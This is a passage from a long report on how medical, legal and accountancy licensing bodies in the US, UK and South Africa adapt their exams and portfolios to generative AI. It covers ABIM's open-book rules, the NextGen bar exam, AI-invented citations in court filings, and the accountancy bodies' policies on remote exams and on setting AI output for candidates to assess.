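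The time limit also restricts look-ups less than it did in the trial. Doctors in the trial had about two minutes a question, so a 70-second look-up used more than half their time. Pasting a question into an AI tool and reading the reply can take a fraction of that. The longitudinal assessment also allows five minutes a question. ABIM raised the limit from four minutes in 2025 after some doctors complained, according to the ACEHP Almanac, a publication for people who run continuing medical education. Five minutes is enough to look up every answer, even in a conventional reference work. Lipner and colleagues had warned that more than 15 extra minutes might change their result, and they tested only one resource, so the trial gives limited support to the longitudinal assessment even without AI.

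Most doctors don't use the full five minutes. ABIM's *Gastroenterology Board Meeting Summary* (2026) reports an average response time of about two minutes in late 2025, close to the open-book time in the trial. This is reassuring about the typical doctor, but it doesn't rule out a minority who copy, because they would hardly change an average over tens of thousands of people.

There is better evidence that scores on the longitudinal assessment used to be related to the care doctors gave. ABIM researchers studied 7,089 general internists and nearly 900,000 of their Medicare patients. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter in their first year of the assessment, 28.6% received at least one test or treatment of little value, against 31% of those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The difference is modest and shows only a correlation, but it links scores on an unsupervised,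 open-book test to the care patients received. These doctors enrolled in 2022 or 2023, when language models were far weaker. If ABIM repeated the analysis for doctors who enrolled in 2026 and found a weaker link, that would be a sign that AI was distorting the scores, though other changes in medicine could also be the cause.

### What a repeat trial would need to measure

A new trial could keep the random assignment and change the conditions. One group would have UpToDate, another could ask an AI model narrow questions, and a third could give it the whole case. Each group would need to be tested under both a two-minute and a five-minute limit, because the time it took to look things up explained much of the 2017 result. The researchers would also have to run the model alone on every question, several times, to learn how much of a doctor's score it could have produced by itself.

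Item discrimination would not be enough as the main result. Researchers usually calculate it against ability estimated from the same exam, so items could still discriminate well even if the exam had become a test of how diligently doctors paste questions into the model. Researchers would also need a separate measure of each doctor's medical knowledge, such as a recent score from a supervised exam without AI. They could then see whether doctors who know more still score higher when everyone has the model, and by how much. The 2018 study of references used doctors' original certification scores in a similar way.

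The check for a single factor would need the same care. If nearly everyone answers nearly every question correctly, the answers vary little, and finding one factor would mean much less than it did in 2017.

The trial should also record what doctors type, what the model replies and whether they change their answers. Without these records, researchers could not tell a doctor who checked a correct reply from one who accepted it unread, or count how often doctors wrongly overrode the model. A trial of the old size would also include too few model mistakes to judge how well any one doctor catches them, since a model that is right 95% of the time makes about six mistakes in 120 questions. The researchers would need to ask many more questions or plant mistakes.

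Finally, the result should count for some of the participants. Volunteers with nothing at stake have little reason to copy, so a trial like the one in 2017 would probably underestimate how much doctors would rely on the model when their certificates depended on it.

### The radiology board's narrower review

Kaufman, Canon and Wagner (2026), leaders of the American Board of Radiology (ABR), explained in August in *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* that they had hired a consulting firm to look at AI in certification. Although radiologists have an especially direct interest in how AI changes their work, the review has so far excluded major changes in clinical practice, including algorithms that could interpret scans independently and replace the work of a diagnostic radiologist. It dealt mainly with how the board's own staff and volunteers may use AI. The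 board requires humans to make all decisions on scores and certificates, and bars anyone from using generative AI to produce exam questions or images. ABIM is less strict on that last point, and is exploring AI that suggests distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

The ABR's exams do not yet cover the clinical use of AI. The board believes it cannot reasonably set a standard level of knowledge and skill because the field is changing quickly and unevenly across thousands of hospitals. It accepts that it will have a duty to test the subject once AI becomes an expected part of effective practice.

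That is a fair reason not to test how well radiologists operate a particular product, but a weaker reason not to test whether they can notice a wrong reading, a skill they need whichever product their hospital has bought. There is also a risk in waiting, which the statement does not address, that radiologists will come to depend on AI well before their practices are uniform enough for the board to set a standard.

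ABIM's position on testing the use of AI is closer to the ABR's than its open-book rule suggests. When members of the Internal Medicine Board asked in May whether ABIM would test the responsible use of AI, McDonald said it might become part of the assessment as it became essential to standard practice. For now, doctors may use AI to answer ABIM's questions, but ABIM has announced no questions about using it well. In autumn 2026, ABIM was asking doctors in five specialties, including endocrinology and infectious disease, what future exams should cover. The resulting blueprints will take effect in July 2028 at the earliest.

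## The new US bar exam and licensing by portfolio

ABIM lets doctors consult almost anything, so it has to police their use of AI. The bodies that examine US lawyers avoid most of that problem by supplying the reference material and blocking everything else. In July 2026 they held the first sitting of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which tests research and drafting as well as knowledge of the law. Some states have also opened, or plan to open, a route into the profession in which candidates submit work they have done for real clients instead of taking the bar exam. The exam is better evidence of what a lawyer can do alone, and the portfolio is better evidence of how she behaves at work. Courts keep finding invented cases in lawyers' filings, and it matters a good deal whether those lawyers lacked ability or good working habits.

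### Nine hours on a locked laptop

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation, writes the exam. Each state or territory that uses it supervises the candidates, marks their written answers and sets its own pass mark. According to NCBE's *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025), the exam takes nine hours over a day and a half, three hours less than the one it replaces. Candidates bring their own laptops to a test site. Under NCBE's *NextGen UBE Test Day Policies*, a proctor must be in the room, and candidates work in a secure browser that stops them from leaving the exam. They therefore cannot open a language model or a search engine.

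Each of the three sections has 40 standalone multiple-choice questions, two sets of questions that are each based on one scenario, and a performance task in which the candidate does a piece of work for a fictional client. NCBE expects candidates to spend 1.8 minutes on each multiple-choice question, 24 minutes on each set and an hour on the task, a total of three hours. The performance tasks account for 30% of the points.

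The exam covers eight areas of law and seven skills: legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling and advising, negotiation and dispute resolution, and client relationship and management (NCBE, 2026). NCBE (2026) confirmed in September that candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate scores for sections or question types. A candidate who knows contract law well but researches badly could therefore pass, and the court that admits her could not tell from her score that her research is weak.

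Candidates need to memorise only part of the law. NCBE's *NextGen Update for Law School Faculty* (2025) explains that the exam outlines put a star beside the topics candidates must know in detail from memory. For the other topics, they must recognise the issue and then work efficiently with statutes or court opinions that the exam provides. This is a narrower kind of open-book exam than ABIM's, because the examiners choose the materials and give every candidate the same ones.

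### Legal research with four sources

NCBE's *Sample Legal Research Performance Task 1* shows how candidates can do research without being able to search for sources. In the scenario, Jane Smith has given Kathy her credit card and a signed note authorising repairs to the brakes on a van. Jane said she meant only the front brakes, but the note doesn't say so, and Kathy spent another $400 on the rear ones. The candidate gets a file of facts and a library of four sources: a statute from the fictional state of Franklin, a scholarly summary of the law of agency, and two Franklin court decisions.

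1. The candidate classifies the statute. It is a primary authority, but it leaves important terms undefined, so she needs the other sources to interpret it.
2. She decides whether one of the court decisions, *Edito Holdings*, is binding in Jane's case. It is.
3. She picks out what the court in *Edito* actually decided. It ruled against a cardholder who had been negligent in checking its statements. One of the wrong options says that the cardholder was bound by the card user's apparent authority, which the court discussed but did not decide.
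4. She writes down two facts that distinguish Jane from the cardholder in *Edito*. For example, the unauthorised use went on for four months in Jane's case and for a year in the other.
5. She identifies the question that the library leaves open, which is how quickly a cardholder must object to a charge.
6. She writes an email to her supervising lawyer on whether Kathy had apparent authority to pay for the rear brakes.

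The format imitates some of the messiness of real research. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Performance Tasks* warns that the facts may be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory, and that some of the legal sources may be unrelated to the task. But Arrington (2025) points out in *NextGen Bar Exam and Legal Research* that candidates do no research of their own. The sample task tells them that they looked for more sources and found none.

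The closed library makes candidates' answers comparable, but it removes the parts of the job that involve finding a source and confirming that it exists. Every case in the library is real within the fictional state of Franklin. AI can also make a less obvious error, citing a real case for something the court never decided, and the task does test for that. A lawyer who can't answer the third question in Jane's case would be unlikely to notice an error in an AI's summary of *Edito*.

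### The first sitting

The July sitting went well in most places but had serious problems in Washington State. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 3,318 people registered and 2,640 finished. Another 647 could not take the exam because of an infrastructure problem at the convention centre in Yakima, and the state bar association cancelled their sitting. NCBE maintains that its own platform worked as designed. Mehta, in *The First ‘NextGen’ Bar Exam in July Had Some Major Issues*, is more critical and also describes delays in Missouri and Maryland, where candidates saw error messages when they should have been answering questions.

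Pass rates rose in four of the six states that used the new exam, according to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026).

| | All candidates, July 2025 (old exam) | All candidates, July 2026 (NextGen) | First-timers, July 2025 | First-timers, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 58% | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Idaho | 81% | 80% | 83% | 87% |
| Maryland | 63% | 69% | 76% | 85% |
| Missouri | 79% | 77% | 87% | 85% |
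| Oregon | 75% | 80% | 79% | 90% |
| Washington | 72% | 74% | 82% | 86% |

Meanwhile, the pass rate fell in 36 of the 43 jurisdictions that kept their existing exams and have reported figures for both years. The difference could come from an easier exam or from slightly more lenient pass marks, because each state that adopted the new exam had to choose a pass mark on a new scale that can't be compared with the old one. Washington's figures are also hard to interpret because many of its candidates never sat the exam.

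Washington's treatment of those candidates may be more informative than the pass rates. Its supreme court ruled that anyone shut out of the July exam who had never failed a bar exam could join the profession as if they had passed (Jack Bog, 2026, *Operation Yakima Recovery*). Those who had failed one before got only a waiver of further application fees. In September, 171 candidates took a makeup exam (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*).

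Washington now has practising lawyers who did not have to pass the bar exam, a group that researchers who study licensing exams usually lack. In July 2025, 18% of the state's first-time candidates failed. If this year's were similar, the court has probably admitted dozens of lawyers who would have failed. Nobody can identify them, but researchers could compare the whole group's record of complaints and discipline with that of lawyers who passed in the years before and after. They could enlarge the sample by including the law graduates Washington admitted without an exam in 2020, during the pandemic. Discipline is rare among new lawyers, so the comparison would detect only a large difference. It would still give better evidence on whether the exam protects the public than most professions can get.

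### An exam based on work before ChatGPT

NCBE agrees that AI is changing what a competent lawyer must be able to do. Smith (2025), its chief product officer, writes that responsible use of AI will become a core part of professional responsibility. She takes responsible use to mean recognising the tools' limits, keeping clients' information confidential, verifying accuracy and exercising independent judgement. Apart from confidentiality, this is close to a definition of error-catching skill.

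The exam does not yet reflect this. NCBE began the research behind it in 2018, surveyed nearly 15,000 practising lawyers about their work, and finished in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. So the newest of the major US licensing exams is based on a description of legal work that does not include generative AI. Smith says another national practice analysis will be essential. The last one took three years, and the exam appeared five years after that. At the same pace, a study begun in 2027 would lead to a new exam in 2035, although NCBE could presumably revise the content of the existing exam much faster.

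NCBE is cautious about using AI itself. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, Scheer (2025), the chair of its board, said that NCBE had not used AI to write or score any live questions, and promised states at least a year's notice before it did. NCBE had piloted some questions written by AI and people together, but these didn't count towards anyone's licence.

Critics of the new exam can argue that language models learned to research, analyse and draft during the eight years NCBE spent moving the bar exam away from memorised rules and towards those skills. In 2023, a team led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the old exam, above the 270 that the strictest states using it now require. The performance tasks may be easier for a model than ordinary legal work, because the packet contains all the relevant law. The model doesn't need to recall cases and has less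 opportunity to invent them. A current model would very probably write a good email about Jane's rear brakes.

This shows that a model could pass the exam, but the exam may still measure something useful about people. The *Edito* questions test whether candidates know that a statute outranks a commentary, that an appeal court's decision may be binding and that a remark in passing is not a ruling. A lawyer has to know these things to supervise a model's research. In this respect, the NextGen exam is probably better preparation for checking AI than the old one, because it puts more weight on reading sources closely and less on remembering them.

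The critics have a stronger argument about how much of the exam should test correcting drafts. If new lawyers now spend more of their time correcting drafts than writing them, an exam based on practice should ask for more correcting. It could do so without giving candidates a live model or any other new tool. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Sample Questions*, some question sets already involve drafting or editing a legal document. An examiner could write a set in which candidates edit an AI's memo on Jane's case. The memo would claim that *Edito* settled the issue of apparent authority and would cite a case that is not in the library.

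### Licensing by portfolio

Long before AI, people complained that bar exams were unlike legal work. Gayle and Acosta (2026) recount that when US states began to use a common multiple-choice test in 1972, sceptics thought it far too simple for the nuances of the law. Some states have now decided to assess legal work directly. Oregon's supreme court approved the state's Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in November 2023. Candidates work for 675 hours under an experienced lawyer and submit at least eight pieces of legal writing, along with assessments of how they handled client interviews and negotiations. Bar examiners then grade the portfolio.

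Washington's state bar association (WSBA) sent its supreme court a similar proposal in April 2026 and hoped to take its first applications in early 2027. WSBA's *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* sets out the requirements:

- 825 hours of paid, supervised practice, which is about six months' work;
- two persuasive legal documents, two objective memos and two written communications advising clients;
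- two client interviews or counselling sessions and one negotiation, which the candidate leads and the supervisor scores against a standard rubric;
- the supervisor's assessment of how the candidate uses research tools to establish facts and manages a workload;
- an open-book exam on Washington law.

Candidates must also show that they understand professional responsibility, either by passing the national ethics exam or by discussing real ethical problems with their supervisor and writing about them. A candidate who chose the second option could get a licence without taking a closed-book licensing exam.

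WSBA's reasons have little to do with AI. It argues that exam results don't predict who will be an effective lawyer, and that the exam excludes people who can't afford months of preparation. In 2023, 84% of white first-time candidates nationally passed a bar exam, against 58% of Black candidates. WSBA also cites a 2015 study of a programme in New Hampshire, whose students did better in simulated client interviews than lawyers with up to two years in practice. The programme selects its students, so some of them would presumably have done well anyway, and the study didn't cover written work done with a language model.

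AI makes the written part of a portfolio much harder to interpret. A candidate in a law office will normally have the office's tools, and a rule against using them would be hard to enforce for six months and make the work less realistic. WSBA has drafted guidance on AI use to accompany the proposal, and requires training on technology, client privacy and data security. It says professional conduct may include "appropriate use of technology". It plans to use attestation sheets to certify the work, and would write them once the court approved the scheme.

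An attestation is a signed promise, so like ABIM's code of conduct, it depends on candidates' honesty, though there are more ways to catch a lie in a law office. A supervisor who has worked with a candidate for six months will probably notice if the candidate can't explain her own memo. But the supervisor is also the candidate's employer, and may care more about whether the memo is good than about who or what wrote it.

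From the six documents, examiners can judge how well the candidate performed with whatever help she had from AI and colleagues. This AI-assisted performance is only weak evidence of unaided skill, because a good memo from someone who understands the law may look exactly like one from someone who pasted the facts into a model. Examiners may also struggle to judge whether a memo is right, since candidates have to protect clients' confidentiality and the examiners will not have the whole file.

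The interviews and the negotiation are better evidence of unaided skill. When a client changes her story halfway through a meeting, the candidate has to respond within seconds, and the supervisor is there to see it. Examiners could also learn more from the documents if they asked candidates why they relied on one case and not another, or what would change their advice. An examiner would learn more about what a candidate understands from a few minutes of these questions than from another signed sheet.

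### Invented cases

The best-known failure of lawyers working with AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in a New York federal court in which two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about thirty years. He said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, and when he grew doubtful he asked ChatGPT whether they were real. The other lawyer signed the filing without reading the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they stood by the cases after the court had questioned them.

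Such rulings have since become routine. Kaplan cited a database of more than 1,900 of them, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, as evidence that exams measure the wrong thing. But a large share of the filings came from people representing themselves, who had never passed a bar exam, so their mistakes are not evidence of what the exam fails to measure.

The lawyers could have prevented almost all of their mistakes by looking up each citation, which takes a minute or two. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, decided by the High Court in London in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research, and he did not need to understand language models better to know that a lawyer should not do that.

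Legal knowledge may also not be enough to spot an invented case without looking it up. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another large firm, who put it into a brief without checking the citations. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the issue for the court, admitted in May 2025 that he had found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing. He discovered that some of them did not exist only when he looked them up to learn more. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

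So these rulings are mostly evidence of a lack of diligence. That weakens the case for changing the exam, because an exam is a poor test of diligence. Candidates know that somebody will mark every line, and even a careless lawyer will check six citations if her licence depends on it. A nine-hour test cannot show whether she would check the sixtieth an hour before a filing is due, when the AI has been right all week. A supervisor who has watched her meet deadlines for six months has a better chance of knowing. This is perhaps the best argument for portfolios when lawyers work with AI, though WSBA does not make it.

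The exam is still relevant, however. Schwartz's excuse was that he didn't know AI could invent cases, and an exam can make sure that every new lawyer knows this. The NextGen exam already covers the ethical rules on competence, diligence and candour to the court, so it could include a question on AI-generated citations without changing its scope. Rulings on invented cases also give a misleading picture of AI's errors, because they record the ones that are easiest to prove. A judge can confirm that a case is invented by looking it up. But if a brief cites a real case for a point that it doesn't quite support, the opposing lawyer may miss the error, and the judge may take it for ordinary advocacy. Catching errors of this kind takes skill as well as diligence, and they will probably make up a larger share of AI's errors as models invent fewer cases.

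### How much a lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association set out US lawyers' duties when they use AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own rules, but state regulators tend to take such opinions seriously. It holds that lawyers who rely on AI output without independently verifying it to an appropriate degree could breach the duty of competence. Lawyers must check the output, including citations, and correct any errors before submitting anything to a court. Managers must set policies on AI and train their staff.

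Under the opinion, how much lawyers must verify depends on the tool and the task. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller batch, read those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate, she does not have to read all the others.

That is sensible, because checking every line by hand would often cancel the benefit of using AI. But it requires a kind of judgement that neither the bar exam nor a rule about citations covers. Suppose she tests the tool on 20 contracts and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, so the tool might get 70 wrong in a batch of 500. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the client will do with the summaries. The test also works only if she can read a contract well enough to notice a mistake in the 20 she checks.

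### The solicitors' exam in England and Wales

Most people who want to become solicitors in England and Wales must pass an exam and work under supervision. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets the requirements, and Kaplan, whose essay argues for testing AI skills, runs the Solicitors Qualifying Examination on its behalf. In the first stage, candidates answer 360 multiple-choice questions, closed book, at supervised test centres. The second stage has 16 practical exercises, including client interviewing, advocacy, drafting and legal research. In the research exercise, candidates get a problem and a set of sources, some of them irrelevant, much as in the NextGen performance tasks. Candidates get no AI system to work with in either stage.

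The SRA has been bolder about AI in legal practice. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors at the firm remain accountable for what the system produces, and the SRA noted that the system would not be able to propose case law because it might invent cases. With these safeguards, the SRA did not need to change the exam to deal with invented cases.

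Candidates also need two years of qualifying work experience, which can include work in a law clinic or as a paralegal. The solicitor who signs it off confirms how long the candidate worked, that the work gave him the chance to develop a solicitor's skills, and whether any concerns arose about his character. Unlike an Oregon supervisor, she does not have to judge whether he is competent, because the SRA relies on the exam for that. This guards against lenient employers and memos written by AI, but the regulator makes little use of two years in which somebody could have seen whether the candidate checks his work.

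## Two accountancy bodies: one ends remote exams, one allows AI in preparation

Accountants, like solicitors, qualify through a mixture of exams and supervised work. In November 2025 two of the bodies that examine them announced decisions about AI. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in Britain, told students that most of them could no longer sit exams at home. Three weeks later the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants (SAICA) confirmed that candidates could use generative AI to prepare for the second of its two qualifying exams. The decisions are compatible, because SAICA's covers only what candidates do before the exam. Neither body lets candidates consult AI while they answer the questions.

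### ACCA's return to exam centres

ACCA has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students, according to The Accountant. It introduced remote exams during the pandemic, with invigilators watching candidates online. Since March 2026 it has offered them only in countries where it has no exam centre. ACCA tells students it is concerned about the security of remote exams as technology evolves. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that technology had pushed remote testing to a "tipping point", and that cheats were probably working faster than the people trying to stop them. One way to cheat was to photograph a question and give the picture to a chatbot, according to *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* in Scottish Financial News.

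There are a few exceptions. ACCA may also allow remote exams for medical reasons, according to *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Students anywhere can still take a separate diploma in sustainability remotely, according to *ACCA Remote Exams 2026* by the tuition company QuintEdge.

Alan Hatfield, an ACCA director, said the vast majority of students already used exam centres. Those who didn't had practical objections, many of them reported in PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!*. Students said Northern Ireland had one centre, and Devon and Cornwall had none. One faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam, and a disabled student asked whether ACCA would make special provision. On the forum OpenTuition, a student posting as maggie8215 (2025) complained that an exam she could have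 fitted into three hours of leave would now take a whole day. Other students thought cheating had been common and blamed the cheats for the change. ACCA does not expect to bring remote exams back in the foreseeable future.

ACCA's explanation to students gives no figures for cheating, so it is hard to judge whether the gain in security justifies these drawbacks. Pass rates are a poor guide to how common cheating was. If 10% of candidates used to sit a paper at home, and a fifth of those passed only because they cheated, moving everyone to a centre would lower the pass rate by two percentage points, which a slightly easier paper could offset. Some students still planned to watch the March 2026 pass rates, expecting them to fall if cheating had been widespread. The rate rose on at least one paper. Clarke reports in *ACCA AAA Q1 Risk Evaluation* that 42% of candidates passed the advanced audit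 paper that month, the highest rate since December 2010.

### AI as a subject in ACCA's new qualification

While ACCA is making it harder to use AI in its exams, it is also adding AI to what students must learn. Its redesigned qualification has eleven exams at three levels, with a further level below for people who don't meet the entry requirements. The first new exams take place in July 2027. ACCA says that at each level students must also pass an "employability module" that combines online learning with assessment.

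ACCA's module with the most AI content is compulsory, even for students whose degrees exempt them from every exam at that level. Its draft syllabus, *Digital Tech and Innovation* (2026), has 14 units. In the programming unit, students write Python code to clean accounting data and do financial calculations, and use the database language SQL to extract records. In the AI unit, they explain how neural networks and language models work, assess what current models can and can't do, and consider how a business could build them into its accounting. Students are also expected to be alert to errors and bias in digital work. The syllabus does not mention any AI tool for students to use, so the assessment may not show how well they work with AI.

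The new exams seem to follow the same approach. From September 2027 students can choose a final-level exam in data science. *The Ultimate Guide to the ACCA SDS Exam*, by the tuition company Astranti, describes a test of three and a quarter hours, with a 50-mark case study and two 25-mark questions, one of them always on programming. Twenty of the 100 marks are for professional skills, including scepticism. At the entry level, ACCA's *Decision-Making with Data (F3)* (2025), a draft specimen paper, has 45 two-mark questions and two five-mark questions. The first question, of a kind students could have answered long before ChatGPT, is about a manager who wants to take random samples of staff before his company changes its holiday policy.

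An exam can test some of the skill of checking a model without giving candidates one to use. ACCA's current performance management paper has had a guaranteed question on data and technology since September 2026. *ACCA APM September 2026*, by the tuition company Acowtancy, advises candidates to check five things about any data model in the question: the sample size, how well the model fits, the quality of the data, whether the model treats correlation as causation, and whether it is biased. These are the right things to ask about any forecast, whether a person or a machine produced it. But tutors can quickly turn such checks into a routine. Acowtancy tells candidates to write one paragraph on each, and a candidate who does this for every model may not know which of the five doubts matters.

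Brand's answer is to use simulations. She said that new modules would help students apply professional scepticism to scenarios that change in real time, instead of relying on "a static exam". This is worth trying because a candidate who is asked to find the errors in a forecast already knows that there are some. In a simulation, a student might accept a sales figure in the first week, then receive a warehouse report in the third week that makes it implausible. The examiner could then see whether the student goes back to the figure without being prompted.

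The module syllabus describes the assessment as interactive and practical but includes no sample task, so it isn't clear whether any of the figures will come from an AI. The modules are online, so unless ACCA supervises the assessments, a student could ask a language model what looks suspicious. ACCA ended most remote exams because of this kind of cheating.

ACCA limits how much a simulation can count. It plans to let students replace up to six of their 36 months of practical experience with optional simulated modules, starting some time after September 2027. However, the simulated months won't count towards a practising certificate or the UK audit qualification, which matter most when the public relies on an accountant's work.

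### SAICA's pre-released case

SAICA's Assessment of Professional Competence (APC) is a single long case study that candidates should be able to complete in about six hours, according to SAICA's *December 2024 APC Examiners Comments*. The assessment has two phases, and Lategan (2025) sets out the rules for the first in *Use of AI in preparation for APC Exam*.

1. SAICA gives candidates a set of documents about a fictional business but not the tasks. They study the industry, work out what problems the business may face, revise the technical topics that the documents hint at, and do any calculations that might help.
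2. During this period they may use generative AI, and SAICA expects them to do so responsibly. They may also work with other candidates, but may not consult anybody else.
3. On the day of the exam they receive further information and see the tasks for the first time. They write the answers themselves, and the permission to use AI no longer applies.

The purpose is to imitate a professional assignment as far as a written exam can. An accountant about to meet a new client would read up on the client's industry, and would now probably ask an AI about it. SAICA also wants to be fair to candidates who have trained in different kinds of work. The ban on outside help stops a candidate at a large firm from asking a colleague who specialises in valuation. A language model can give much of the same help and is available to everyone, though some candidates may have a better one than others.

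SAICA candidates do not see the questions until the exam begins, so SAICA does not need a rule like ABIM's against copying questions into an AI tool. But candidates can ask an AI to predict the questions. Suppose one candidate reads the documents closely and uses a model to test her understanding, while another asks it to predict ten likely tasks and memorises the answers it writes. If the predictions are good, both candidates may do well, and the examiners see only what they wrote on the day.

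The extra information is the main defence against prepared answers, because it changes the facts. The examiners' comments on the December 2025 exam suggest that this works reasonably well. In one task, weaker candidates applied the accounting rules for joint arrangements but disregarded the terms they had received that day. In another, they recited the five principles of government procurement without connecting them to the business. Someone with a memorised answer would fail in this way, whether an AI, a tutor or the candidate had written it. Some candidates also wrote about Coursier, a company in the case that charges customers a fee for deliveries, as if it earned commission. Many real delivery platforms do charge commission, so candidates could easily have made this mistake by relying on an AI's general account of the industry or on their own general knowledge. The examiners do not say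 how many candidates had used AI.

The exam can therefore show that a candidate understands a business well enough to apply what she knows to new facts without help, but not whether she used AI in the first phase, used it well, or checked its output.

SAICA also assesses trainees through supervised work and assessment forms. A 2026 guideline, summarised in Accounting Academy's *SAICA guideline on responsible use of AI in completing SAICA assessment documents*, lets trainees use AI on the forms as long as the content is authentic and they remain accountable for it. A supervisor reading a fluent account of what a trainee learned from an audit has difficulty telling how much AI contributed, as does a bar examiner reading a memo in a portfolio.

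### ChatGPT's work as exam material

Unlike most licensing exams, the December 2025 exam gave candidates AI output to assess. SAICA's *Examiners Comments on the Assessment of Professional Competence December 2025* (2026) describes three of the seven tasks as involving such output. Candidates had no access to AI during the exam, so these tasks tested their judgement of output that the examiners had chosen.

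| AI material | What candidates had to do | Competent or better | Borderline | Not competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's suggested performance measures for Coursier | Criticise the list and choose the five best measures | 48.2% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| Two figures from ChatGPT in a company's valuation of itself | Find errors in the valuation and answer tax questions | 19.0% | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| An AI summary of how to sell to government, in the documents released early | Find legal and ethical problems in a hotel's sales plan | 52.5% | 31.4% | 16.1% |

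The first task comes closest to testing whether candidates can catch errors. The early documents stated that Coursier had no interest-bearing debt, but ChatGPT's list included the ratio of debt to EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which is useless for a company with no debt. This served as a planted error, whether ChatGPT made it or the examiners added it. Most candidates caught it, but some did not and proposed debt ratios of their own.

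The task has three weaknesses, though, as a measure of how well any one candidate catches errors. It contained only one clear error, so luck matters a good deal. Candidates also knew that the list came from ChatGPT and that they were supposed to criticise it, while an accountant at work often has neither warning. And the examiners thought that a candidate could argue for every other measure on the list, so rejecting one could not be counted as a definite mistake. Someone who distrusted the whole list could catch the debt ratio and lose little for rejecting good suggestions, provided that her own five measures were sensible. The percentages don't show how well candidates caught errors either, because they cover the whole task, including the choice of measures.

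In the valuation task, the finance director of a motorcycle lender had valued the company by multiplying its EBITDA by a number from ChatGPT. He had also used ChatGPT's figure for the extra return investors expect from shares. The examiners consider ChatGPT an unreliable source and list both numbers among the errors and doubtful assumptions that competent candidates found.

That is a fair objection to a figure with no other support, but it is a weaker test of candidates than the debt ratio. A candidate can write that ChatGPT is unreliable without knowing whether the multiple is too high. A better answer would also say how to check the multiple, for example against the prices buyers recently paid for similar lenders. If examiners give credit for the objection alone, candidates will learn to make it whenever they see the word "ChatGPT", even when the figure is right.

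Spotting other errors in the same valuation required more knowledge. The director had used banks' prime lending rate as the risk-free rate, when he should have used the yield on a government bond. He also assumed the company would grow by 6% a year for ever, which the examiners considered too high. Nearly half of the candidates fell short of competence on the task as a whole. The examiners blamed this largely on the task's mix of subjects and on weak answers about tax, so the result doesn't show that nearly half would miss an AI's mistakes.

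Several of the remaining tasks also asked candidates to check somebody else's work, with no AI involved. In one, outside accountants had drafted entries for a bonus scheme and recorded half of the expected cost as a liability, when they should have recorded two-thirds. In another, consultants had compiled a file to help auditors confirm the value of an investment, and candidates had to explain why the documents in it were not enough. Only 19.2% were competent at that, almost the same as for the valuation. A language model could have drafted those entries or compiled that file, and candidates would have needed the same knowledge of accounting and auditing to find the faults. Accountancy exams can therefore test a good part of the skill of catching errors with the kind of material they have always used. But the tasks do not reproduce the working conditions that encourage automation bias.

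### ICAEW, CIPFA and the US exam

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) still allows some remote exams. Its *Exam guide business and digital strategy* (2026), published a month after ACCA's move away from remote exams took effect, lets candidates take a two-and-a-half-hour paper in the middle of the qualification either at an exam centre or with remote invigilation. ICAEW said in 2024 that reports of cheating were still rising, and according to Kingsley Napley, it says that very few high-stakes assessments now rely on remote invigilation.

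ICAEW is also changing its syllabus, and its new qualification will be complete when the advanced exams start in July 2027. ICAEW's *ACA Syllabus Handbook* (2026) explains that as routine work declines, accountants need the skills to work with the output of automated processes, and it lists professional scepticism as an essential skill. That would be a good reason to include more tasks like SAICA's, but it does not settle whether candidates should have AI during the exam.

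The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), whose members mostly manage public money, bans AI in live exams under its *Acceptable use of Generative AI in Assessment Policy* (2025). In coursework and case studies that count towards the qualification, students may use AI only as a source, with a clear reference, like a book or an article. Training providers may let students use AI in other work if they explain in advance which tasks it is for, and students should check what it produces. The policy also bans using AI to mark work that counts towards the qualification.

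Treating AI as a source works well for facts but less well for reasoning. If a student cites a model for the size of a council's pension deficit, the marker can look the figure up. But the marker can't tell from the reference whether the student asked the model for one figure or for the whole argument. ABIM's ban on copying questions has a similar gap.

In the United States, candidates take the certified public accountant (CPA) exam at Prometric centres, as doctors do for the USMLE. *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating* (Han, 2026) describes staff who screen candidates with metal detectors, have them raise their sleeves and trouser legs, and inspect their glasses, then repeat the whole process after every break. These measures are stricter than a webcam at home could be, but they only enforce a decision to test people without AI and do not justify it.

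### Cheating and validity as reasons for a ban

An examining body can exclude AI for reasons of security or validity. The security concern is that some candidates will get forbidden help that others do not have. The validity reason applies when the body has considered what its credential should certify and concluded that it should certify what a person can do alone.

The security and validity reasons are easy to confuse because they lead to the same rule in an ordinary exam. If the examiner gave every candidate the same AI model and blocked everything else, the security reason would disappear, because nobody could gain an unfair advantage by using AI. But the validity reason would remain, since a candidate who knew little could still pass by handing in the model's answers.

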